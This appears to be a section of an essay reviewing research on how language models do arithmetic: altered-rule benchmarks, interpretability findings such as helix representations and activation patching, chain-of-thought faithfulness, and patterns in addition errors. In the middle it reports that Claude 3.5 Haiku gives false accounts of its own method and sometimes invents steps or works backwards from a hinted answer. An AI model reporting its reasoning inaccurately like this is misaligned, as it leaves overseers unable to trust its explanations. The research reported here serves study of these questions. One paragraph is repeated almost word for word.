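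These results are now out of date. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on number puzzles in various bases, and the two most advanced, GPT-4o and o1-mini, solved all of them. But *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports a base-5 addition in which DeepSeek-V3 got one of six digits wrong, despite hints and examples. A wrong answer in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) is more informative. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, a model answered 116, the ordinary base-10 sum, instead of 146.

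A base-9 sum looks like a base-10 sum, so a wrong answer may come from practice with base 10 rather than an inability to follow a new rule. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) tried to avoid this by inventing names for logical operators, which take two values, each true or false, and return one. AND, for instance, returns true only if both inputs are true. The invented name TARN stands for an operator that returns true only if both inputs are false. Each problem gives the operator's full table of results and then a chain to evaluate, such as (true TARN false) TARN false. The part in brackets is false, and false TARN false is true.

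One study tested five models on four familiar operators and four with invented names. On chains of five steps, GPT-4o got 99.5 per cent right with both sets, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.5 per cent with the familiar operators and 98.5 with the invented ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made no mistakes with either. Only Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with the invented names, falling from 98.5 to 87.5 per cent at five steps and from 94.5 to 66.5 at eight.

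A ninth operator, ZENT, helps to explain Llama's difficulty. ZENT is an invented name for the familiar operator XOR, which returns true if exactly one input is true. Llama got 96 per cent of the eight-step ZENT chains right, so the strange names weren't the problem. Llama did worse on operators whose behaviour it had seen less often, even when it was given their tables.

GPT-4o was equally accurate on the two sets, but it answered five-step chains of AND or OR with a single token and wrote an average of 343 tokens of working for the invented operators. Rao and colleagues call the short answers pure retrieval. That conclusion may be hasty, because a chain of ANDs is true only if every input is true, and checking this hardly needs written steps. On two-step chains, however, the familiar name seems to have lowered accuracy. GPT-4o answered all 50 XOR problems with one token and got 62 per cent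 right, compared with 82 per cent when the same operator was called ZENT.

### New rules to be found from examples

In *MATHEMAGIC* (2025, revised 2026), O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues examined much more closely how familiar arithmetic influences models' answers. They took short calculations such as 15 + 4 from the worked solutions in GSM8K because models have probably memorised many of the results. They then changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. The table shows what each change does to 123 + 10, which is normally 133.

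| Change | Example | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the meanings of symbols | + means × | 1230 |
| Swap two digits in the question and the result | 1 and 2 change places | 133 |
| Reverse the digits of every number | 321 + 1 = 322, reversed | 223 |
| Rotate the digits of every number | 312 + 1 = 313, rotated | 331 |
| Add a constant to the result | add 5 | 138 |
| Negate the result | put a minus in front | −133 |
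| Keep only the remainder after a division | divide by 11 | 1 |
| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value | cos 60° + 10 | 10.5 |
| Write the result in another base | base 8 | 205 |

A program picks the calculation and the details of the change at random, so the researchers can always make a fresh test. They used five sets of 405 questions. In one version, the model gets between 0 and 512 solved examples and has to find the rule itself, while in the other, the question states the rule. The next table gives the percentages correct for three of the eleven models in their main comparison.

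| Model | No rule, no examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 | 83.7 |

All three models got 19.8 per cent of the questions right when they had neither a rule nor an example. A model in that position gives the ordinary answer, and in 400 of the 2,025 questions the altered rule happens to give the same answer. This happens, for example, when 1 and 2 are swapped in 123 + 10, or when 2 + 2 is read as 2 × 2. The two answers match in 65 per cent of the questions with rotated digits, but never when the rule negates the result. When O'Brien and colleagues removed all 400 questions, no model scored above 0.4 per cent without a rule or an example.

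Remembered answers therefore can't explain scores above that floor, and GPT-5 scored far above it. With 512 examples and no statement of the rule, it did slightly better than when the question stated the rule and gave no examples. The other two models did much better when told the rule. Qwen2.5 72B could apply most of the rules but often couldn't find them. Even with 512 examples, it got 24.9 per cent of the reversed-digit questions right without the rule and 85.3 per cent with it. The exception was changing the base, where it got only 43.6 per cent right even when told the rule.

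An answer marked wrong may still be reasonable when the model has seen only one or two examples, because, as Wittgenstein's argument about rules suggests, a single example such as 2 ◇ 1 = 5 fits many rules. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, turn each explanation that led to a wrong answer into a small program. If the program reproduced all the examples and the tested model's answer, they counted the answer as valid. Counting these answers raised GPT-5's score by 59 points when it had seen one example, but by almost nothing when it had seen sixteen.

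They also tested whether the models were ignoring the examples as mistakes, by giving them examples that each followed a different rule. With 64 of these, Qwen2.5 14B used ordinary arithmetic in 44.5 per cent of the questions where doing so was wrong, compared with 14.5 per cent when it had 64 examples that all followed the same rule. So the model did respond to a consistent rule, even when it failed to work out what the rule was.

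In the most revealing experiment, O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the task. One swaps the meanings of familiar signs, so that + might mean multiplication. The other replaces the signs with letters, so that 5 + 4 becomes 5 A 4. In both, the model has to work out from examples which operation each mark stands for. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 99.6 per cent right with letters and only about 44 per cent with swapped signs.

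This shows that Qwen2.5 72B can learn what a new sign means almost perfectly, and that its failures came from what it already associated with old signs such as +. A low score on altered arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that a model can only recite, just as a high score on ordinary arithmetic is poor evidence that it does more. However, using letters may make learning a new rule look easier than it is, because each letter stood for an operation the model already knew.

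The diamond puzzle has the same advantage as the letters, since ◇ has no standard meaning in arithmetic that could interfere. A stricter test could define a + b as 3a − b, so that 2 + 1 is 5, and ask for the x that makes x + 1 equal to 5 + x. The answer is still 4, but in ordinary arithmetic the equation has no solution. People would probably find this version harder too. O'Brien and colleagues did not test any people, so nobody knows how far 44 per cent is below a person's score.

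Training on altered arithmetic didn't give Qwen2.5 7B a general skill at finding rules. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on eight of the nine changes and tested it on the ninth. Its score rose by 31.3 points when the ninth change was negation, but fell by 25.5 when it was swapped digits. However, Qwen2.5 7B is a small model that received little extra training, and GPT-5 did well on the task without any. GPT-5, from 2025, was the newest model they tested, so current models may well do better than 87.7 per cent.

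### Remembered methods

None of these experiments rules out recall of methods. Textbooks explain all nine changes in *MATHEMAGIC*, and GPT-5 may have done well by trying familiar ideas until one fitted the examples. The diamond puzzle requires a new rule, but school algebra books teach how to solve 3x − 1 = 15 − x.

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of recalled methods in the training text. They estimated how much each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of that text had influenced two models' responses to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

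For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, as expected if each fact came from the few documents that mention it. For mathematical problems, a document that influenced one response often had a similar influence on responses to other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents often showed how to get a solution, using a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were combining procedures from many documents into a general strategy rather than retrieving answers.

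These are estimates from a small part of the training text, and the rest could contain some of the answers. But the difference between facts and mathematics is hard to explain if the models were reciting in both cases. The difference also fits the counting argument, according to which a model can be right about large numbers only by using some method.

People disagree about what recalling a method would show. De Prony's workers followed a procedure that others had chosen, so their correct sums were weak evidence of thought. A pupil who solves a new equation by the method her teacher taught her also borrows a procedure, yet most people would say that she thought about it, partly because she had to recognise that the method applied. A model solving the diamond puzzle has to recognise this too, since the question doesn't mention linear equations. A new rule therefore gives a defender of the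 performance view stronger evidence than new numbers do. A process theorist will still want to know whether the model carried out the method or found a shortcut, such as guessing the only whole number that fits.

A problem that needs a new method would answer the complaint about borrowed procedures, but such problems are difficult to set in arithmetic. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tries to do so by training models on arithmetic without zero, then testing them on problems that require it. The models, which use the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had difficulty with these problems, but those first trained on ordinary language did better. It isn't clear why, and small models of an old design can't show how today's largest ones would perform.

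A tester can make sure that a puzzle's numbers are new by choosing them at random, and that its rule is new by making one up. To make sure that the method is new, the tester has to know every method in the model's training data. This is possible with a small model trained from scratch, but not with one trained on a large part of the internet. For large models, the nearest substitute is a problem that no mathematician has been able to solve.

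## What happens inside a model when it does arithmetic

A correct answer to a new puzzle can rule out memorization, but it can't show whether the model used a method or a shortcut. Researchers can look for the method directly, because they have access to everything the network computes. They can record its activity as it adds two numbers, then repeat the sum with any part of that activity altered, which isn't possible with a pupil.

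### Finding a circuit

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in a text, and a stack of layers updates these lists one layer at a time. The model uses the last token's final list to predict the next token. The layers update the lists with two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information already in a token's list. A circuit is a group of components that researchers have identified as carrying out a particular computation.

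Researchers looking for a circuit often start by giving the network many sums and recording its activity at some layer. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact about each sum from that activity, such as whether the first number is even. If the probe works on new sums, the activity contains that information.

A network may not use the information that a probe can recover from its activity. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained small networks to halve even numbers and to turn an odd number n into 3n + 1. A probe could recover the remainder when n is divided by 8 from a trained network's activity, but it did just as well on a network whose weights were still random. These networks read numbers in base 8, where that remainder is the last digit, so the network didn't need to work it out. The probe did better on a trained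 network than on a random one at recovering the first digit of the answer, which depends on several digits of n.

Researchers therefore also change the activity and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they might run a model on 36 + 59 and save its list of numbers for the token "36" at one layer. They then run it on 12 + 59, paste the saved list over the one for "12" and measure how much the model's score for 95 rises. A large rise means the pasted list contains information the model uses. In ablation, they delete part of the activity, or replace it with its average over many questions, and see what the model can no longer do. Both methods test whether an internal state helps cause the answer, as Yetman's account of representation requires.

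### Adding on a clock face

Some of the clearest results come from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to zero at a fixed value, like hours on a clock. Nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 − 12 = 2. Such networks often get all their training sums right long before they can do new ones, which suggests they memorise first and find a general method later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

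The delay depends on how many different numbers a network trains on. In bases 6 and 8, all of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's networks fitted their training numbers within 1,500 steps. Those with few training numbers then took tens of thousands of steps to do well on new ones, or never did. The delay almost disappeared once networks had about 500 different training numbers in base 6, or somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 in base 8. A network's score on its training questions is therefore very weak evidence of whether it has found a general method, just as answers within the table's range can't be used to tell the two diamond programs apart.

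In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a single-layer network does modular addition once it can solve sums it wasn't trained on. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the method, which researchers call the Clock algorithm. The algorithm represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a clock face, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees from the top and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

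A network can do this by multiplying and adding coordinates. If the clock's hand has length 1, its tip at 9 o'clock is at height 0 and −1 to the right of the centre, with the minus sign meaning left. At 5 o'clock, the tip is at height −0.87 and 0.5 to the right. By a standard rule of trigonometry, the height for the sum is the product of the two heights minus the product of the two rightward distances, which is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5, or 0.5. The rightward distance for the sum is the first height times the second rightward distance, plus the second height times the first rightward distance, which is 0 × 0.5 + (−0.87) × (−1), or 0.87. A point 0.5 up and 0.87 to the right is at 2 o'clock.

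A process theorist can conclude that gradient descent sometimes finds a general method that nobody programmed and that works on sums that weren't in the network's training data. This doesn't show that the network thinks, since it only does this one kind of sum. It also doesn't show which method a different network will learn. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that other researchers found a different method, the Pizza algorithm, in some equally small networks.

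### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three language models trained on general text, each with 6 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 and Llama 98.0.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that nine values described much of how a model represents a number. One value rises steadily with the size of the number. The other eight give its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position because they have the same last digit. Combining the steadily rising value with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

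To add 36 and 59, the model can rotate around all the circles at once. On the circle of 10, 6 and 9 make one full turn plus 5. On the circle of 2, an even number plus an odd number gives an odd one. On the circle of 100, the result is 95. Using several circles makes small errors less harmful. A slight inaccuracy on the circle of 100 might make 94, 95 and 96 hard to tell apart, but only 95 ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models use the Clock algorithm for accuracy, because GPT-J's record of a number's size is too noisy for reliable addition.

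Researchers used activation patching to test whether the models use the helix. In GPT-J, they pasted in a version of a number's list rebuilt from only the helix's nine values, rather than the complete list. At the layers where patching worked best, this version had 86 per cent of the complete list's effect. A smooth curve with nine values but no circles had 37 per cent of that effect. As a check, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, which had no relevant effect.

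In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix that represents their sum, and later MLPs turn it into the token for the answer. GPT-J could still complete 80 per cent of the sums when only 1 per cent of its neurons worked normally and the rest were fixed at their average values.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find exactly how the MLPs combine two helices into one, which is the central step in this account. They suspect that the network uses trigonometric rules like those in the clock example but, like Nanda and colleagues before them, could not isolate that computation. The rotation is therefore an inference from what enters and leaves these layers. The inference is reasonable, but a process theorist who cares about this step should want more evidence.

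The helix explains addition better than it explains the diamond puzzle. Kantamneni and Tegmark also asked GPT-J for x when x − a = 0, a much simpler equation than the puzzle's 3x − 1 = 15 − x. On this task the helix had 68 per cent of the full effect, slightly less than a general statistical summary of the same size, so the model probably represents numbers in some other way as well. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. Other models split a number like 36 into separate tokens for 3 and 6, so they must do something extra. GPT-J dates from 2021, so the finding is better evidence of what training on general text can produce than of what today's models do.

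### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues gave a less tidy account of arithmetic in the same three models. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism they found as a collection of heuristics, each of which works for a limited range of sums, instead of a single algorithm.

Suppose a model used three simple rules to work out 36 + 59. The first would favour answers from 80 to 98, because the numbers are in the thirties and fifties. The second would favour answers that end in 5, because the last digits are 6 and 9. That leaves 85 and 95. The third would favour answers of 90 or more, because both numbers are in the upper half of their decade. No single rule gives the sum, but together they pick out 95.

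The helix and the heuristics may partly be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but it could equally be responding to a position on the circle of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with repeating curves based on the helix. When they replaced the real inputs with these curves, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. This fits the helix well, but some of what the neurons do may be less regular.

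The models' heuristics are more general than a table of answers. A rule about last digits helps with hundreds of sums, while a table's entry for 36 + 59 is useless for any other. People also mix partial methods, for example by working out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 - 1. Someone who thinks that calculating requires one principle for every case will still count the heuristics against the models.

A table's entry for 36 + 59 works only for that sum, while a rule about last digits helps with hundreds of sums. People also mix partial methods, for example by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1.

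Mamidanna and colleagues studied slightly longer sums, such as 42 + 20 − 15, to find the least computation a model needs to solve them. In Llama 3 8B, they stopped the tokens from exchanging information for nearly half of the layers by replacing each token's list with its average over many other sums that had the same token in the same place. In those layers, the model could process "42" as a number but could not combine it with the 20. They then let the last token receive information from the other tokens for only two layers. After that, the model had to compute the answer using the last token alone.

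On sums of the form A + B + C, this restricted model got 99.5 per cent of the answers that the full model got right. So the model can leave all the adding until the end instead of adding the first two numbers as it reads them, as a person might, though the full model may still do some of the adding earlier. The restrictions did more damage to multiplication, where the figure was 71 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 50 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. A process theorist can conclude that a model need not take its steps in the order a person would, but this matters only to someone who thinks a good process has to be a human one.

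### The model's account of its own method

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers found two paths working in parallel, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. The helix also represents a number's size and last digit separately, although the researchers here used a different method on a different model.

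When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal way of doing it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model's explanations as evidence of its process. The model's description of carrying is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, but a false report of how the model got the answer. In an oral examination like Turing's, it is easy to confuse an explanation of the answer with a report of the process. If a model explains why x = 4 no longer solves a changed diamond puzzle, anyone can check the explanation without knowing what happened inside the network. But if the model adds that it first collected the terms in x, only evidence from inside the network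 can confirm that claim.

The mismatch is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't think. A person who knows at once that 7 + 8 is 15 may have no idea how she got it, and might describe the method she learned at school if a teacher insisted on an explanation. People can usually report the steps of a longer calculation, so a fairer comparison would use a problem that the model solves in several steps.

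Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Researchers needed several hours to understand a circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words. The result is a well-studied example of how a model can add, but it concerns short sums in a small model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and current models may add differently.

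### Whether the written steps do the work

A chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, because the model could have reached it in some other way, or could give the same answer if the written steps were wrong.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this on three small models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Liu took GSM8K school problems that each model had solved, altered the written solution, pasted it back in as though the model had just written it, and had the model give a final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.

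| Text before the answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Everything correct | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |

The numbers in the steps made almost no difference as long as the right answer was at the end. When the final number was wrong, Qwen and Llama copied it more than 90 per cent of the time, even though every step above it was correct. On the diamond puzzle, this would be like reading "4x = 16" followed by "x = 7" and answering 7. Gemma's scores are lower throughout because the pasted format doesn't suit it.

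Qwen got 39.9 per cent of the problems right when the wrong number was removed, compared with 7.6 per cent when it was present. In about three-quarters of the problems that the models got right only after the removal, the answer was one operation away from the last number they could see. The models could finish the calculation in these problems, but they copied the wrong number when it was present.

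The models' copying depended on the wording, however. Liu put a wrong number at the end of a correct solution and varied the words around it. When the text presented the number as what the answer "should be", Qwen copied it 77 per cent of the time and Llama 85 per cent. When the text presented it only as a note, the rates fell to 21 and 34 per cent.

This copying shows less about reasoning than it may seem to. The last number in a model's own solution is normally the result of the steps before it, so copying it is sensible. A pupil who writes "x = 4" at the bottom of her working and then copies the 4 into the answer box isn't thinking about algebra while she copies. A process theorist should look instead at what the models compute while they write the steps, and Liu makes no claim about that. The low scores without any steps suggest that writing them does something useful. Still, the models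 mostly failed to correct errors that an attentive pupil would notice, such as going from 4x = 16 to x = 7.

The shortcut also seems weaker in larger models. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights rejected a planted wrong number at least 70 per cent of the time. Today's leading models are far larger, so Liu's result is a poor guide to them.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model's written steps sometimes match its internal computation and are sometimes made up. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 internally, as its written solution implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but researchers found no trace of one. If the question included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted number.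 A process theorist therefore has to judge written steps case by case, according to whether the model used them to reach its answer.

### A workspace for unwritten steps

Larger models can also take several steps without writing any of them down. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how they do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Sekatskaya cites as evidence of deliberation. The team worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

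The researchers' method finds, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later. They calculated these patterns by averaging the effects of small changes in activity across 1,000 texts. The patterns make up what they call the J-space, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of such effects. At any point in a text, they can list the words whose patterns are most active, including words the model never writes. Only about 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

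Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied part of the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the J-space, followed in later layers by "seven". They also gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing out any steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, as the calculation requires. Activation patching confirmed that each number appeared in the layers that mattered for computing it.

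This is closer to what a process theorist looks for than anything in the studies of two-number sums, because the model appears to form intermediate results and build on them. The restricted Llama model, by contrast, could add three numbers without combining any of them until the end. The two findings are compatible, because 21, 42 and 49 also all appeared at the last token.

To test whether the model uses the patterns in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one pattern for another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model activates "spider" and answers 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions that required one unwritten step, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet and Opus, and 54 per cent in Haiku. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of AI models, has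 applied the same method to Qwen, an open model that also answers the spider question without writing any steps.

Swaps worked much less well with numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced countries, months, animals and number words in questions about each, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 attempts with countries, but in none of the 48 with number words. They suggest the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a form their method doesn't capture.

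Another experiment shows that number swaps can work. The model read a passage whose lines were 46 characters long, and the researchers changed numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties. When asked, the model then gave the line length as 65 instead of 46, and the first letter of the number as S instead of F. But when asked to continue the passage, it still broke lines in the right place, and no numbers appeared in the J-space. So a model can use the same quantity automatically in one task and through the J-space in another. Researchers could try a similar swap on the 16 in the diamond puzzle, but a failure would be hard to interpret because results with numbers have been mixed.

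Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active patterns at every token. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. On GSM8K, it lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps did work that the J-space would otherwise have done. This is better evidence about chains of thought in large models than Liu's experiments on small ones, and it suggests that written steps often matter.

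It is less clear how much this resembles human deliberation. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes information available for reasoning and speech by broadcasting it to many specialised brain systems. They claim that the J-space has several of the same functions as conscious access in people, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Sekatskaya goes further, writing that the research "decisively" establishes processes analogous to human deliberation. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, see several close similarities but also discuss limits to the comparison and propose further tests. One limit is that the brain's broadcasting relies on signals that loop back to earlier areas, whereas a language model's activity passes through its layers only once for each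 token.

A process theorist can reasonably conclude that these Claude models sometimes reach an answer through intermediate results that affect what they do next. The models date from late 2025, so the finding is much more relevant to current systems than the work on GPT-J, although newer models may differ. The finding doesn't answer Gottlieb and colleagues' question about structure, because the method lists active concepts without showing how the model connects them. For 5 ◇ x, it might display "five", "three" and "fifteen", but that wouldn't show whether the model had substituted 5 for a or for b.

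## What wrong answers show

A model's mistakes are another clue to how it works, and researchers can study them without looking inside the network. A solver that has grasped a method should be able to use it on every case the method covers. If it fails on easy cases, or on longer versions of cases it can solve, it may never have grasped the method.

The Tower of Hanoi, a popular example, has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest to the third peg, then the nine onto the largest. Moving nine disks works the same way, and so on down to one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 511 for nine disks and 1,023 for ten.

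In *We should not describe LRM's as “thinking”* (2025), the mathematician who blogs as mathbabe argues that for anyone who knows the method, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is no harder with ten disks than with nine, and that models that can solve only the smaller stacks don't understand it. The blogger's 16-year-old son found the method in about three minutes and then knew how to solve the puzzle for any number of disks.

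The usual reply is that competence, or what a system can do in principle, differs from performance, or what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous in the 1960s. People who know the grammar of their language still stumble over sentences when tired or distracted. Likewise, the son showed that he knew the method, but he might well have made a mistake if he had had to write out all 1,023 moves for ten disks.

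If every wrong answer is explained as a failure of performance, no result could show that a system lacks a method. Anyone who gives this explanation needs some evidence that the system has the method, such as the kinds of mistakes that careless use of it would produce.

### Adding very long numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for patterns in the mistakes models make when they add. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers and told each model to write just the answer. Every model that worked without code became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most models made some mistakes by 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it sometimes failed to run it or miscopied the result.

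Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the wrong answers. The first is misalignment, where the model adds digits from the wrong columns. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 answers. The second is a failed "close carry", where the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or doesn't carry from one that adds up to 10.

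Wrong carries and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's errors came mostly from wrong carries, and the other two models' errors came mostly from misaligning the numbers.

Close carries are difficult for a system that writes its answer from left to right. For example, 2745 + 1254 is 3999, but 2745 + 1255 is 4000, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the question. A pupil who works from right to left already knows about the carry when she reaches the thousands. A model that writes only the answer has to get the carry right before it writes anything. (Turing's wrong sum was a different case, since the column with the missing carry added up to 12.)

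Errors in aligning numbers seem to be connected with how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits, which leaves no shorter group at the end. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned numbers, they most often shifted them by three places, the length of one full token. The Gemini models seem to read one digit at a time, and they usually shifted numbers by one place. These errors are apparently slips of one token, similar to a person skipping a digit when copying a long number.

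Bie and colleagues also tested whether failed carries behave like independent slips. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others, it will get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so a sum of 50-digit numbers typically has ten. With a slip rate of 1 per cent, the model would get about 90 per cent of such sums right (0.99¹⁰). At 100 digits, with about twenty close carries, it would get about 82 per cent right, although it would be no worse at any single step.

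To check this, they took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before failing one. The counts were often close to what independent slips would produce, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B. But several models did better than expected on the last close carry.

Bie and colleagues conclude that models have not found a reliable way to add and use error-prone strategies instead. But adding two random 20-digit numbers almost always requires carrying between columns (fewer than one in 50,000 such sums do not), so a model that gets a good share of them right must have some way of dealing with carries, even if it is unreliable. The errors are therefore poor evidence that these models were only imitating the look of a sum.

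These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. Some newer results show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models got more than half of multiplications of numbers with up to eight digits right, but every model failed at 15 digits. Long additions were much easier for them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 97.7 to 99.6 per cent on two-digit problems and lower scores at four and six digits. But for numbers of the same length, a longer chain of carries did not always lead to more mistakes, so the number of opportunities for a slip can't fully explain the mistakes.

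### A slip or a rough method

A pupil who forgets a carry usually knows an exact method and has failed to follow it, but a model may not have one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found signs that it estimates carries on a continuous scale.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. Wen and colleagues define the pressure to carry into the hundreds as 1.4 + 0.11, or 1.51. Rounding down gives 1, the correct carry. They propose that the model estimates this pressure with a small random error and then rounds down. An error of 0.05 doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can change the carry from 1 to 2. The model's mistakes clustered where the pressure was close to a whole number, and the typical random error was about 0.05.

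The model's activity often contained the right information even when it wrote the wrong digit. Wen and colleagues used probes to read the column's sum and the pressure to carry from this activity, and changed the model's digit when it didn't match those readings. This corrected about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged. They also pushed the activity towards a higher carry, which made the model favour the next digit up. Borderline cases needed a smaller push, as the theory predicts.

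The model seems to add each column well and to have trouble mainly with the carry. Whether this counts as competence depends partly on how the word is defined. The model has a method that usually works and fails in predictable places, but Wen and colleagues have not found an exact rule inside it.

People also find carrying the hard part of mental arithmetic, because they have to remember the carried digit while they add the next column. Hardly anyone could add two 50-digit numbers in their head, but many people could do it on paper. GPT-5's much better scores with more reasoning show that writing out the working helps models too. But a model can't forget the numbers as a person might, because it can consult every digit of the question at every step. People also often notice a dropped carry when they check a sum. Bie and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether a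 person forced to answer from left to right would make the same mistakes.

Some of the models' mistakes look nothing like human slips. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent expected by chance. If the digit should have been 4, the model was far more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. On average, its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent.

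A pupil who drops a carry in a long multiplication typically gets a digit that is one too low, which turns odd to even or even to odd. The model's errors would make more sense if it tracked odd and even separately from the exact digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix allows this because it includes a circle that repeats every 2. Bolton and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind but haven't yet looked inside the models to test it. They found no such pattern in the Llama and Gemma models, which were much less accurate. Borderline carries also didn't explain the multiplication errors, so the account of addition doesn't apply to all arithmetic.

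### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

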